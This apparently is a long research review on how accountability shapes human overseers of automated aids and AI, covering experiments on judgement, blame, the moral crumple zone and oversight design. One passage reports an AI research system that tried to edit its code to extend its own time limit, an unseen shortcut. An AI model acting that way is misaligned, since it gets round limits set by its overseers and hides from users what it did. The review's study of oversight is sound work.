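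Suppose the demand raised the share of pilots who felt accountable by 50 percentage points and reduced missed failures by 0.4 per pilot. Dividing 0.4 by 0.5 gives 0.8 fewer missed failures for each pilot whom the demand caused to feel accountable. Detecting a reduction of 0.4 would take about 73 pilots in each group, if scores varied as in the earlier calculation.

The division is valid only if the demand affects errors solely through the feeling, which is hard to guarantee. A pilot might check more because a reviewer will see the recording, without feeling any more answerable. Researchers could test for this by telling the pilots partway through that the review was cancelled. Pilots who had been checking only for the reviewer should then check less, while those who had come to feel answerable should keep checking as much as before. The result would matter to an airline or a hospital, where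 reviewers can examine only a small share of decisions.

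## Who asks, when, and about what: the conditions under which accountability improves judgement

Experiments with automated aids have mostly tried one version of accountability at a time. Psychologists who study judgement without machines have varied the demand itself, changing who will ask, what they will ask about and whether people have already made up their minds. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of this research, Lerner and Tetlock asked when accountability reduces biases in judgement, when it does nothing and when it makes them worse. They concluded that people are most likely to think carefully and self-critically when they:

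- learn before deciding that they will have to explain themselves
- do not know what the audience thinks
- expect questions about how they decided, and not just about the result
- believe that the audience is well informed, wants an accurate answer and has a legitimate reason to ask

In practice, few demands for accountability meet all of these conditions. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, said in an interview for Beck's *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

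Almost none of this research involved an automated aid, so applying it to overseers is an inference.

### Agreeing with the audience, or defending a decision

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports the clearest test of the first two conditions. The 325 participants gave their opinions on four political issues, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some answered anonymously. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant, whom the experimenters described as liberal, as conservative or not at all.

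Participants also wrote down their thoughts on each issue, some before they took a position and some afterwards. Coders rated the thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity. Someone who saw only one side of an issue scored 1, and someone who saw two sides but did not connect them scored 3.

| Audience | Complexity of thoughts written before taking a position | Complexity of thoughts written afterwards | Position taken after writing thoughts (1 to 7, higher is more liberal) |
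|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 |

People who did not know the audience's views could not pick a safe answer, so they tried to anticipate objections from any direction. Tetlock and colleagues call this pre-emptive self-criticism. People who knew the audience's views had the easier option of shifting their own views towards them. People who had already committed themselves to a position used their thinking to defend it, so accountability made their thoughts simpler.

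Everyone who was accountable knew they would be before taking a position, including the people who wrote down their thoughts afterwards. Early warning was therefore not enough, because people also had to think before they committed themselves. An overseer may know that a manager will review their decisions, but if they click to accept the aid's advice and only then fill in a box explaining why, they will probably look for reasons to justify accepting it.

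Participants shifted their views towards the audience's only if they had written down their thoughts first, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected conformity to be automatic. They seem to have imagined how the other person saw the issue and taken on some of that view. If overseers do the same, those who side with an aid because their employer likes it may sincerely believe that they weighed the evidence.

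None of this shows that accountable people reached better answers, since there is no correct opinion on the death penalty. Even the group that scored highest for complexity averaged only about 2 out of 7, meaning its members did little more than hint at another side to the issue.

Legitimacy matters for a different reason. According to the review, as Beck quotes it, people who think an illegitimate audience is trying to influence them may assert their views more strongly or stop engaging with the task. Patil and colleagues add that people react badly to controls that portray them as lazy or incompetent. A nurse who believes the hospital reviews overrides only to justify cutting staff has more reason to produce acceptable numbers than to examine each patient more carefully.

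### Giving weight to irrelevant information

Even when accountability makes people think harder, their judgements can get worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, gave 160 students two prediction tasks. In one, they predicted the grade average of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. In the other, they rated how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser. Half of the students expected a recorded interview about how they had used the information, and the experimenters promised the rest complete confidentiality.

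Some students received only the useful facts. Others also received facts that at least 80% of an earlier group had judged useless for the prediction, such as how often Robert played tennis. Such facts tend to pull predictions towards the average, a tendency psychologists call the dilution effect.

| Average distance of predictions from the midpoint | Useful facts only | Useful and irrelevant facts | Reduction |
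|---|---|---|---|
| Grades, not accountable | 0.58 | 0.32 | 45% |
| Grades, accountable | 0.62 | 0.11 | 82% |
| Child abuse, not accountable | 2.35 | 1.45 | 38% |
| Child abuse, accountable | 2.55 | 0.45 | 82% |

Accountable students worked hard to find meaning in irrelevant facts. One decided that Robert must be emotionally unstable, and so a poor student, because he had never dated anyone for more than two months. Another took his cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality.

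Accountability made students use more of the information they were given, whether or not it was useful. Accountable students do not seem to have just been cautious, making predictions near the average because these are easy to defend. When students had only the useful facts, accountability did not make their predictions more moderate. When Tetlock and Boettger gave students additional useful facts that pointed the same way, accountable students made more extreme predictions than the others.

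Tetlock and Boettger raise another objection themselves. People normally assume that what someone tells them is relevant, so the students may reasonably have thought the experimenters included the tennis for a reason. The experimenters did warn them in the instructions that they might not find the information useful, which weakens the objection but does not remove it. Overseers are likely to make the same assumption about a screen, because somebody chose what to display on it. Those who do will give weight to irrelevant information, whether or not dilution counts as irrational.

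This limits how far the flight task's results apply to jobs with more irrelevant information. Each event in that task had one decisive instrument, so an extra look could only help. A doctor checking an AI's diagnosis may have a long patient record to read, most of it irrelevant to the question. Suppose two diagnoses are equally common, a scan puts the chance of one at 90%, and the doctor will treat for it if the chance is at least two in three. If irrelevant notes pulled the doctor's estimate 45% of the way back to even odds, it would fall to 72%, and the doctor would still treat. If they pulled it 82% of the way back, the figure for the accountable students, it would fall to 57%, and the doctor would not treat.

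Doctors may dilute much less than students, but the example shows that dilution can produce either under-reliance or over-reliance. Irrelevant details make the overseer more likely to dismiss the aid's correct warning when that warning is the decisive fact, and more likely to accept the aid's mistake when the decisive fact is a reading that contradicts the aid.

Something similar may have happened in the hiring experiment, where a warning about errors led people to read more chatbot transcripts, even though none of the planted errors could be detected from them.

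### Process and outcome accountability

Patil and colleagues report that laboratory research generally favours process accountability over outcome accountability. The usual explanation is that people pay attention to their method when they will have to explain it, but having to answer for the result doesn't show them how to get it right. Outcome accountability may also cause enough stress to make thinking more rigid, especially when luck affects the result.

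A 1996 experiment by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates shows both the advantage and a weakness of the research. Potter (1998), in *Effects of process vs. outcome accountability, responsibility, and identifiability on solution quality*, describes the design. Participants estimated how likely a person was to hold a certain attitude, using background information that was only partly relevant. The process group expected an interview about how and why they had used the information. The outcome group expected feedback on their accuracy, with a prize for the five best performers.

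According to Patil and colleagues, process accountability made people's estimates better calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities matched the facts more closely. But the process group expected a conversation, while the outcome group expected a contest. Patil and colleagues suggest that being interviewed makes people feel that the experimenter values their views, which could explain some of the benefit. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) note that participants who had to account for their process often took in more of the relevant information but were also more likely to take in irrelevant information, as one would expect from the dilution experiment.

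The advantage of process accountability also depends on the task. Across three studies in *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment* (2011), de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga found that process accountability improved judgement when each piece of information simply added to or subtracted from the answer. It had no such advantage when the answer depended on how the pieces combined, a kind of task people did better by comparing a case with others they remembered. Patil and colleagues write that outcome accountability improved performance on these complex tasks, but the 2011 paper's abstract claims only that the advantage of process accountability did not extend to them.

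Even the advantage on simple tasks is uncertain. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports two experiments, one with each type of task, in which participants had to justify their judgements on randomly chosen trials. This made them less confident on those trials but changed neither their accuracy nor their strategy.

In Potter's own experiment, participants proposed solutions to a parking problem that had no single right answer, then chose their best. Those who had to justify in writing how they generated their solutions chose worse ones than both those who had to justify the solutions themselves and those who justified nothing. Having to explain every step may discourage people from trying unusual ideas. But none of Potter's predictions were confirmed, so this surprising result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

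Sluga's dissertation, *Hour of Judgment*, compares process and outcome accountability across a wider range of tasks. One experiment concerns learning to predict from several cues, and three concern puzzles that require sudden insight. Another covers decisions in two kinds of environment, one where it is best to weigh all the cues and one where the best cue outweighs the rest. The comparison between these environments is the most useful for oversight, because some alerts can be resolved with a single decisive check and others require weighing many pieces of evidence.

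### Searching for information takes time

Overseers usually work with an aid day after day and have to keep deciding whether to trust it. Moser, Wolff and Soucek studied a similar situation, without an aid, in *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique*. They analysed data from 76 students who played managers mentoring a trainee. At each of up to eight stages, the students could open reports on the trainee, most of them unfavourable, before deciding whether to keep mentoring, dismiss or transfer the trainee.

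One group heard that a committee had picked the trainee. Two other groups heard that they had made the choice themselves, which usually makes people slower to give up. One of these two groups also heard that they would have to explain the quality of their decision processes to an expert committee.

When choosing which reports to open, students who expected to face the committee were less likely to favour good news than students who had chosen the trainee but faced no committee. This difference appeared mainly in the early stages. Later, students in general became more inclined to open good news, and expecting to face the committee did not fully prevent this.

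Moser and colleagues attribute this to two effects of search. The students learned more about the trainee by reading more reports, but to see new reports they had to keep the trainee for another stage, which gave them another decision to justify. They conclude that process accountability makes people search more fairly at first and leads them to quit only later, once they feel they know enough.

The evidence about search is stronger than the evidence about quitting. The tests that show an effect on quitting either combine the accountable students with those who had not chosen the trainee, or rank all three groups in order, so neither isolates the effect of the committee. The experiment also has the same problem as the flight task. The instructions told accountable students to gather information carefully, and that clear goal might have changed their search without any committee.

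If the explanation is right, a hospital that keeps using a doubtful diagnostic tool "until we have enough data" could find it harder to stop each month, because its staff would be accumulating decisions to defend as they gathered evidence. They would do better if they could collect the evidence without acting on the tool's advice.

### What counts as a good process

Most laboratory studies of process accountability don't tell participants what counts as a good process. According to Patil and colleagues, this partly explains the studies' good results, because people who don't know which method their audience prefers choose one that almost anyone would accept. In an organisation, staff usually know the approved procedure, so process accountability can lead them to follow it even when it is a bad one.

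The condition about unknown views applies to methods as well as opinions. If the approved procedure is to open the aid's report, read the confidence score and tick a box, overseers can satisfy a process review without looking at any independent evidence. This would be much harder if reviewers asked which evidence could have shown the aid to be wrong.

Outcome accountability gives people more freedom to depart from a procedure, but they can misuse that freedom. Patil and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which people who had to answer for their accuracy made less use of a prediction rule the experimenters gave them and looked for something better. Patil and colleagues see this as a sign that outcome accountability can encourage ingenuity. But an overseer who abandons a sound rule and does worse has under-relied on it. People who must answer for every miss may find it hard to accept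 a rule that is known to be wrong some of the time, even if they cannot do better themselves.

The students in the flight task who were accountable for accuracy don't fit neatly into either category. They had to answer for correct responses, which are outcomes, but they expected to justify them in an interview, as people under process accountability do. The distinction also mattered less than usual in that task, because reading the right gauge and believing it practically guaranteed a correct answer. The experiment therefore can't show whether an employer should ask about method or results.

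The students could also guess the interviewer's views. They knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was sometimes wrong, and they could assume that the interviewer knew this too. "I followed the gauge" was the easiest answer to defend, and following the gauge was also correct. Knowing what the audience thinks may make people think less, but it doesn't make them less accurate when the audience is right.

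### When the audience has a view about the aid

Employers who have bought a decision aid usually want staff to use it. If overseers know this, agreeing with the aid becomes easier to defend than disagreeing, and having to justify their decisions could increase over-reliance. Overseers who answer to a sceptical audience, such as a professional body that campaigns against the technology, may reject good advice because rejecting it is easier to defend.

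The most relevant evidence from working professionals comes from *Do the Right Thing*, in which staff from several advertising agencies predicted how much consumers would like 12 advertisements, after giving their private opinions and seeing market research data. Accountability moved each group towards the type of evidence its own department respected. Staff in the account and research departments gave the data more weight, while staff in the creative departments, where colleagues tend to value personal judgement, gave the same kind of data less weight.

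Accountable staff also became more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate, whereas the accountable students in the dilution experiment became less confident. So an organisation can't tell from overseers' confidence whether accountability is helping them.

People also tailor evidence for their own superiors. Aghazadeh and colleagues cite a study of auditors judging whether a company could stay in business. Subordinates who knew their supervisor's view were more likely to present evidence that supported it.

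In their own experiment, Aghazadeh and colleagues asked 410 people online to imagine owning a house and estimate its value. Some needed the estimate to decide whether to sell. The others would report it on a loan application, where a lender might question it. Everyone then received a lower estimate from either an estate agent or an algorithm and could revise their own. Half were also told that 90% of the adviser's estimates were accurate.

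The table shows how much weight people gave the advice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted completely). The two approximate figures follow from averages across both advisers, assuming groups of equal size.

| Adviser and decision | No accuracy rate given | 90% accuracy rate given |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, whether to sell | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Algorithm, loan application | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Agent, whether to sell | About 0.57 | About 0.67 |
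| Agent, loan application | 0.58 | 0.79 |

When people were not given an accuracy rate, they relied more on the algorithm if a lender would see the result. Aghazadeh and colleagues had not predicted this, but they suggest that an algorithm seems objective and so is easier to defend. In another experiment, people relied relatively more on the algorithm when their goal was to be objective than when it was to be accurate. The Canadian judges and lawyers who used prediction software to lower their professional risk may have reasoned similarly.

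A more mundane explanation is that the advice was always 6% below the person's own estimate, and a borrower might accept a lower figure to avoid trouble with the lender. But that should have made the agent's advice more attractive too, and it hardly did when the advice came without an accuracy rate.

Telling people that the adviser was 90% accurate made them rely more on the human agent in both kinds of decision, but it increased reliance on the algorithm only when they were deciding whether to sell. Aghazadeh and colleagues had predicted this pattern because they expected people under scrutiny to judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's.

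These results are suggestive but not strong. The three-way interaction behind the predicted pattern is only just significant on an ordinary two-sided test. The loan application also created little extra accountability. Those in the loan condition rated their concern about justifying the advice at 3.82 out of 7, compared with 3.44 for those deciding whether to sell. Because the researchers calculated the advice from each person's own estimate, the experiment can't show whether relying on the advice made anyone more accurate.

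The lender in this experiment had no stated opinion of algorithms, and none of the experiments with aids, from the flight task to the diagnosis study, varied what the audience thought of the aid. The research on human opinions and advice suggests the following predictions, which none of those experiments tested.

| What overseers believe about the audience | Accepting wrong advice | Rejecting right advice |
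|---|---|---|
| It favours the aid | More often | Less often |
| It distrusts the aid | Less often | More often |
| Its view is unknown | Less often | No more often, if they can tell which evidence is relevant |

In signal detection terms, overseers who know the reviewer's view of the aid should mostly become more or less ready to override it, while those who don't know it should become better at telling wrong advice from right. An experimenter could test this by telling some overseers that the reviewer is enthusiastic about the aid, others that the same reviewer is sceptical, and a third group nothing about the reviewer's view.

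Outside the laboratory, it is hard to keep people from knowing the views of those they answer to. Staff usually know what their manager thinks of a system, and many answer to several audiences at once. A radiologist may expect questions from a hospital that wants the AI used, a patient who distrusts it and a court whose attitude nobody can predict. Tetlock told Beck that having many audiences should in principle encourage more complex thought, but that it can also leave people unable to decide. A radiologist with hundreds of scans to read might instead try to satisfy only the audience most likely to ask questions.

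## When people answer for what they cannot control

Having to justify a decision can reduce errors only if the overseer can do something about them. In the earlier model of checking, accountability raises what the overseer loses from an uncaught error. But if the overseer has too little time for a check to catch anything, or no authority to stop an error they see, no loss is large enough to make checking worthwhile. Critics of human oversight argue that many overseers are in this position, and that holding them accountable decides who gets the blame without preventing any errors.

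*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes an extreme case in which the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq War, killing three aircrew. The operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision, and the prospect of an inquiry would not have given them more time. Their displays were also confusing and often wrong, and they had too little training.

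### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that after an accident involving an automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had chosen to keep the reactor running despite weeks of trouble from a clogged pipe that helped set off the accident.

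Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the automation disengaged, leaving pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring it to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft.

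Elish acknowledges that the operators' actions at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, but objects that the search for causes tends to stop with the operators. This is encouraged by certification rules, which count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when the handover goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and reporters and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians had almost no way of knowing anything was wrong, and that investigators had months to find the cause before the public heard about it. Elish picked these cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often the wrong person gets the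 blame.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer for the research institute Data & Society, apply the idea to people who use AI agents. An agent plans and carries out a task by running code, editing files and using other software. Its user therefore delegates both the work and the decisions about how to do it, and the result may look fine even if the agent took a bad shortcut. Passi and Singh give the example of Sakana AI's "AI Scientist", a system for automating research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A user who saw only the finished results could not have known this, but would still be the person who approved them.

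### What would count as adequate control

The usual argument for holding operators responsible for what they cannot control is that somebody has to be answerable. A machine can't pay compensation or lose its licence, and if operators could always plead lack of control, nobody might have a reason to prevent the next accident. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines cannot be. The disagreement is about which people should be held accountable and how much control they need to have had.

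Under US aviation law, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. By this standard, a person has adequate control if they can make the final decision. OpenAI took a similar position when it introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025. Passi and Singh quote its assurance that users are always in control, because the agent asks permission before consequential actions and users can stop it at any time.

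Passi and Singh set a more demanding standard. Users must know what the system can and cannot do, see enough of what it is doing, and be able to change its behaviour and step in before a failure does harm. Employers should assign oversight only to people who have the time, training, authority and expertise to do it. The Patriot operators would pass the simple test because they had a veto, but would fail most of this one.

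Under the simple standard, everyone knows beforehand who will have to answer for an accident. Under the demanding one, almost any overseer could argue afterward that their training or information was inadequate. That is a real drawback, but an overseer who has only ten seconds to veto a decision still lacks meaningful control. The drawback is mainly a reason to settle whether conditions are good enough before the work starts.

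Responsibility could also move away from the person overseeing the system. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) proposes placing it entirely on the humans who configure an agent, under strict liability, so they would be liable for harm even if nobody could prove they were careless. A firm could then no longer defend itself by citing the agent's own reasoning.

But it matters who counts as having configured the agent. Passi and Singh describe users setting an agent's task, permissions and limits before it starts. An employee who chose those settings from a menu might count as the responsible person, and the rule would then put the blame back on the employee. The rule would work better if it named the firm as responsible.

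### Feeling responsible for an unavoidable crash

A system can also take control away from overseers to make them safer. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects overseers' sense of responsibility in *Don't blame me*. They analysed data from 274 people who had watched videos of ten flights by an autonomous delivery drone. In each flight, a critical situation arose and a sound signalled that the participant should take over. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

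A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available depending on the participant's group. In the first nine situations, the correct action was always among those left. In the tenth, every action led to a crash for all groups. Participants then rated how far they agreed that they were responsible for the crash.

People with one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. The effect was large, with the number of options accounting for about 36% of the variation in people's ranked answers, by a standard measure calculated from the published test result. People with one option also felt they had done less to cause the crash and understood less about it.

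The effect on views of the AI is less clear. The paper's abstract says that judgements of the AI's responsibility did not change between groups, but its results section reports a significant difference between the group with one option and the group with six. Judgements of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly.

In the tenth situation, the drone was lost whatever people chose, yet those with six options felt more responsible for the loss than those with one. Faas and colleagues conclude that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice, but nobody had one in that situation. People seem to have responded to the appearance of choice, perhaps because their choices had mattered in the first nine situations.

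Faas and colleagues worry that designers will offer overseers pseudo-choices, meaning options that make no real difference. Their own results suggest that this could work, at least on people who have previously had real choices. An overseer with several useless buttons might willingly accept blame for a failure that none of them could have prevented. So although the airline pilots who felt more accountable made fewer errors, feeling accountable is not evidence that an overseer has any control.

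Restricting participants' options improved their decisions only when one option was left. Participants with two options were not significantly more accurate than those with six. The interface was therefore safest when the human contributed least, and that version was safe only because the simulated AI was always right until the final flight.

### Learning less from a near miss

Most experiments on accountability last a single session, so they can't show how it affects what people learn from their mistakes. *Lessons We Don't Learn*, which reports Stanford research on pilots, examined this effect. After a near accident, a pilot may think about what they could have done to reduce the danger, such as checking the altitude before descending. The researchers expected such thoughts to help pilots learn, and expected pilots accountable to superiors in their organisation to have fewer of them.

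Two studies tested the prediction that accountability to superiors reduces self-critical thoughts and, with them, learning. In the first, researchers analysed reports that experienced pilots had filed in a NASA database after real dangerous incidents, looking at the pilots' thoughts about what might have been and the lessons they drew. In the second, researchers randomly assigned college students to different conditions of accountability, then had them fly a simulator in which they met dangerous incidents. Both studies supported the prediction.

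Each study makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. Pilots who answer to a supervisor may differ from other pilots in experience or in the kind of flying they do, but random assignment rules this out for the students. The experienced pilots, unlike the students, had careers to protect. However, researchers can only count the thoughts people express. A pilot who fears a supervisor might leave self-criticism out of a report and still learn from the incident.

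The kind of accountability may matter too. Markman and Tetlock, in *Accountability and Close-Call Counterfactuals*, compared people who had to answer for how they made decisions with people who had to answer only for results. Reactions to a clear win and to a win that was nearly a loss differed more among those accountable for their process. An overseer should also treat a near miss differently from a clear success, because luck may have rescued a bad decision. Someone who answers only for results has less reason to examine a near miss, since the result was fine.

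Imagining how an accident could have gone differently can also mislead the people who investigate it. In experiments reported in *Choosing remedies after accidents* (Morris, Moore and Sim, 1999), many participants who had done this then chose remedies aimed at human error, even in a domain where such remedies otherwise had little appeal. It is easier to imagine a pilot pressing a different button than to imagine a different control room. A pilot may learn from asking "what could I have done?", but a manager who asks only what the pilot could have done may leave a bad display in place.

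None of this research involved decision aids, so how strongly it applies to them is uncertain. If it does, an employer could see fewer errors in the first month of a strict review system, but its overseers could learn more slowly how the aid fails.

### Does the blame fall on the person or the machine?

Elish's cases suggest that observers blame the human. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found experimental support for this in four studies with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a team that processed loans at a bank and had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The team was either two humans or a human and an AI, and nothing in the story showed which member was at fault. Some participants imagined being the human in the team, and others judged an employee.

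| Whose responsibility people judged | Responsibility with a human teammate (0 to 100) | Responsibility with an AI teammate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own (study 1) | 40.81 | 47.81 | +7.00 |
| Another person's, serious harm (study 2) | 51.42 | 65.59 | +14.17 |
| Another person's, minor harm (study 2) | 53.83 | 64.96 | +11.13 |
| Their own (study 3) | 48.49 | 58.85 | +10.36 |
| Another person's (study 4) | 55.08 | 64.10 | +9.02 |
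| Their own (study 4) | 45.30 | 55.64 | +10.34 |

People gave the human more responsibility in every comparison, even when they were the human in question. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to the belief that an AI has less autonomy than a person, so the human must have exercised the discretion. The studies were not preregistered, and accepting blame for an imaginary loan had no real consequences. Still, the effect was consistent, and it appeared when people could easily have blamed the machine.

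Participants had to guess who was in control, and the human was a reasonable guess, so the study does not quite demonstrate the moral crumple zone. Showing that people blame the wrong party would require participants to blame the human even after reading that the human had little control.

An organisation can shift responsibility the other way by describing the AI as a colleague. Emma Wiles of Boston University led an experiment on this with managers in human resources and finance. According to SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026), 1,261 managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors, and the researchers kept the 813 responses they considered reliable. Everyone received the same documents, but some managers read that an AI tool had produced them, others that the author was a human colleague called Alex, and others that it was an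 AI team member called Alex-3.

Calling the AI an employee instead of a tool made little difference across the whole sample. But among managers whose organisations already had AI on the organisation chart, Wiles found that the employee label reduced the number of errors they caught by 16%, increased requests for additional review by 44%, and shifted perceived accountability from the manager to the AI. BCG, the consulting firm whose staff took part in the research, summarised it in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026). The summary overstates the result by giving similar figures as though they applied to managers in general.

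The subgroup was also small. About 23% of the managers said their organisation listed AI agents on its chart. If the same share holds among the 813, the subgroup had about 187 people, or 62 for each label. Organisations were also not randomly assigned to list AI agents, so those that did may differ in other ways that affect how their managers review work.

The extra requests for review might make up for some of the missed errors. Suppose a manager normally catches half the errors and sends 45% of documents to a second reviewer, who catches half of the errors left in them. Together they catch about 61%. With the AI labelled as an employee, the manager catches 42% and sends on 65% of documents, and together they still catch about 61%. If the label affects the second reviewer in the same way, the total falls to 58%. These rates are invented, apart from the 16% drop in errors caught and the 44%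 rise in requests for review, but they show how a manager could catch fewer errors without the organisation noticing, because a colleague would catch more of them.

Wiles's result is compatible with that of Nyilasy and colleagues. People may hold a human more responsible when the teammate is an AI rather than another human, and still hold the AI more responsible when its employer calls it an employee rather than a tool. Both could happen in the same workplace, which would be more worrying because a manager who regards the AI as accountable may check its work less, even though everyone else holds the manager accountable.

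Telling reviewers whether a person or an AI made a decision can affect their oversight even when nobody mentions responsibility. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a 2026 experiment in which more than 1,300 Greek teachers reviewed a student's work with a grade that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient. The researchers told teachers at random that the grade came from either a fellow teacher or an AI. Teachers corrected lenient grades about equally often in both cases, but they were significantly less likely to correct a harsh grade if they thought it came from an AI, which widened the gap in grading fairness by 22%.

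That figure describes a gap, so we cannot tell from it how many more students would keep an unfairly low grade. The teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade were younger, held postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, traits an employer might well look for when choosing someone to oversee an AI.

### When is following a wrong aid negligent?

Blaming an overseer fairly requires knowing why they followed the aid. Jovchevski and colleagues associate negligence with the weak form of automation bias, where the overseer never looks at the contradicting evidence. When the stakes are high, this may be a moral failure to pay proper attention. Their objection to the strong form, where the overseer looks at the evidence and still defers to the aid, is instead that the overseer gives up some autonomy and fails in their duty to use their own judgement.

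The teachers probably deferred to the AI. If the AI label had made them stop looking at the student's work, they would probably have missed more lenient errors as well as more harsh ones. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, suggests that people see strictness as a sign of competence. Training these teachers to check more often might achieve little, because they may already have looked at the work and decided that the AI's standards were better than their own.

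Deferring to an aid that turns out to be wrong can still be reasonable. Suppose a question has two possible answers, an expert is right 80% of the time, an aid is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the aid is right is

0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 69%

An expert who always deferred to the aid would be wrong in 31% of disagreements, while one who never deferred would be wrong in 69%. But if unusually good evidence in a particular case justifies the expert in being 95% confident, the chance that the aid is right falls to 32%, and deferring becomes a mistake.

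Jovchevski and colleagues might answer that the expert still has a duty to exercise judgement. An expert who weighs the aid's record against the strength of their own evidence meets that duty. The criticism applies better to overseers who defer but cannot say why the aid deserves more trust than what they have just seen.

Failing to look is not always negligent either. Moray's argument about sensible sampling implies that a fair reviewer would ask how often the overseer usually checked, not only about the case that went wrong. Lack of time can also excuse a failure to look. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss Lavender, a system that the Israel Defense Forces used in the Gaza War to list potential targets, and evidence that analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds approving each one. They argue that if the analysts had no time to verify the targets, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful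 or malicious use of the system, not automation bias. The people who decided how to use the system would then be responsible.

Jovchevski and colleagues are less consistent about the Patriot missiles. They call this a case of automation bias because the operators followed the system despite having seen that it was unreliable. But an operator cannot tell from general doubts about a system whether a particular aircraft is friendly. With ten seconds and faulty displays, the operators may have had no realistic way to find out. If so, they should be exempt by the paper's own reasoning.

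It can be hard to tell whether an overseer looked. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* recommends judging AI agents by records made at the time rather than by their explanations afterwards. The pilots who shut down an engine after the false fire warning had false memories, which is a good reason to judge human overseers by records too. Those records would need to show what was on the screen and how long the overseer had to read it.

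## Designing oversight around these findings

An organisation that wants its overseers to catch an aid's errors has to decide what to hold them accountable for, when to tell them, who will question them and how much time to give them. The evidence is much stronger for some of these choices than for others. In the table, evidence is direct if researchers varied the relevant condition among people working with an aid and measured their checks or errors. It is indirect if it comes from correlations or from studies of judgement without an aid.

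| Design choice | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Make overseers answer for accuracy or overall performance | Direct | Students made fewer errors of both kinds, though the goal alone may explain it |
| Don't make them answer for speed | Direct | Students who had to do so checked less than students who answered for nothing |
| Rely on a written notice that they are responsible | Direct, unfavourable | No detectable effect on checking in the hiring experiment or on accuracy in the diagnosis experiment |
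| Tell them before they decide | Indirect | People who had already taken a position used their thinking to defend it |
| Choose a well-informed reviewer whose view of the aid they don't know | Indirect | People shifted their opinions towards those of a known audience |
| Ask how they decided, as well as whether they were right | Indirect | Better judgement on some tasks without an aid, no gain on others |
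| Compare their account with a record of what they checked | Untested | Pilots sincerely remembered signs of fire that had not been there |
| Question agreement with the aid as often as overrides | Untested | People corrected an AI less often when correcting it took extra typing |

These grades show how closely the evidence matches the design choice, not how strong the evidence is. The case for holding people accountable for accuracy rather than speed rests on a single experiment with students.

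Reviewing how overseers check an aid's decisions is untested, but a simple calculation supports it. If an aid is wrong 5% of the time and the overseer accepts everything unread, a manager who looks at the results of ten randomly chosen decisions has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of finding no errors. The manager would discover the problem much sooner by asking what the overseer looked at.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, warn that overseers who have to file a report after every override may let a bad output stand. An organisation can avoid this by being as likely to question overseers when they accept an output as when they override it.

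### Training, prompts and a second person

Interviews are costly, so a cheaper alternative would be useful. Skitka's team tested several in the experiment where 144 students did the flight task, 48 of them alone and the rest in 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot did the tracking and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the instruments. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to do, in place of a real co-pilot's other duties.

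Pairs and individuals did not differ significantly on either kind of error. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of half a wrong directive. It also tested only one way of adding a person, in which the co-pilot watched the same screen, saw the same announcements at the same moment and had sums to do. A second reviewer who decides the case separately, without seeing the aid's advice, might be more useful.

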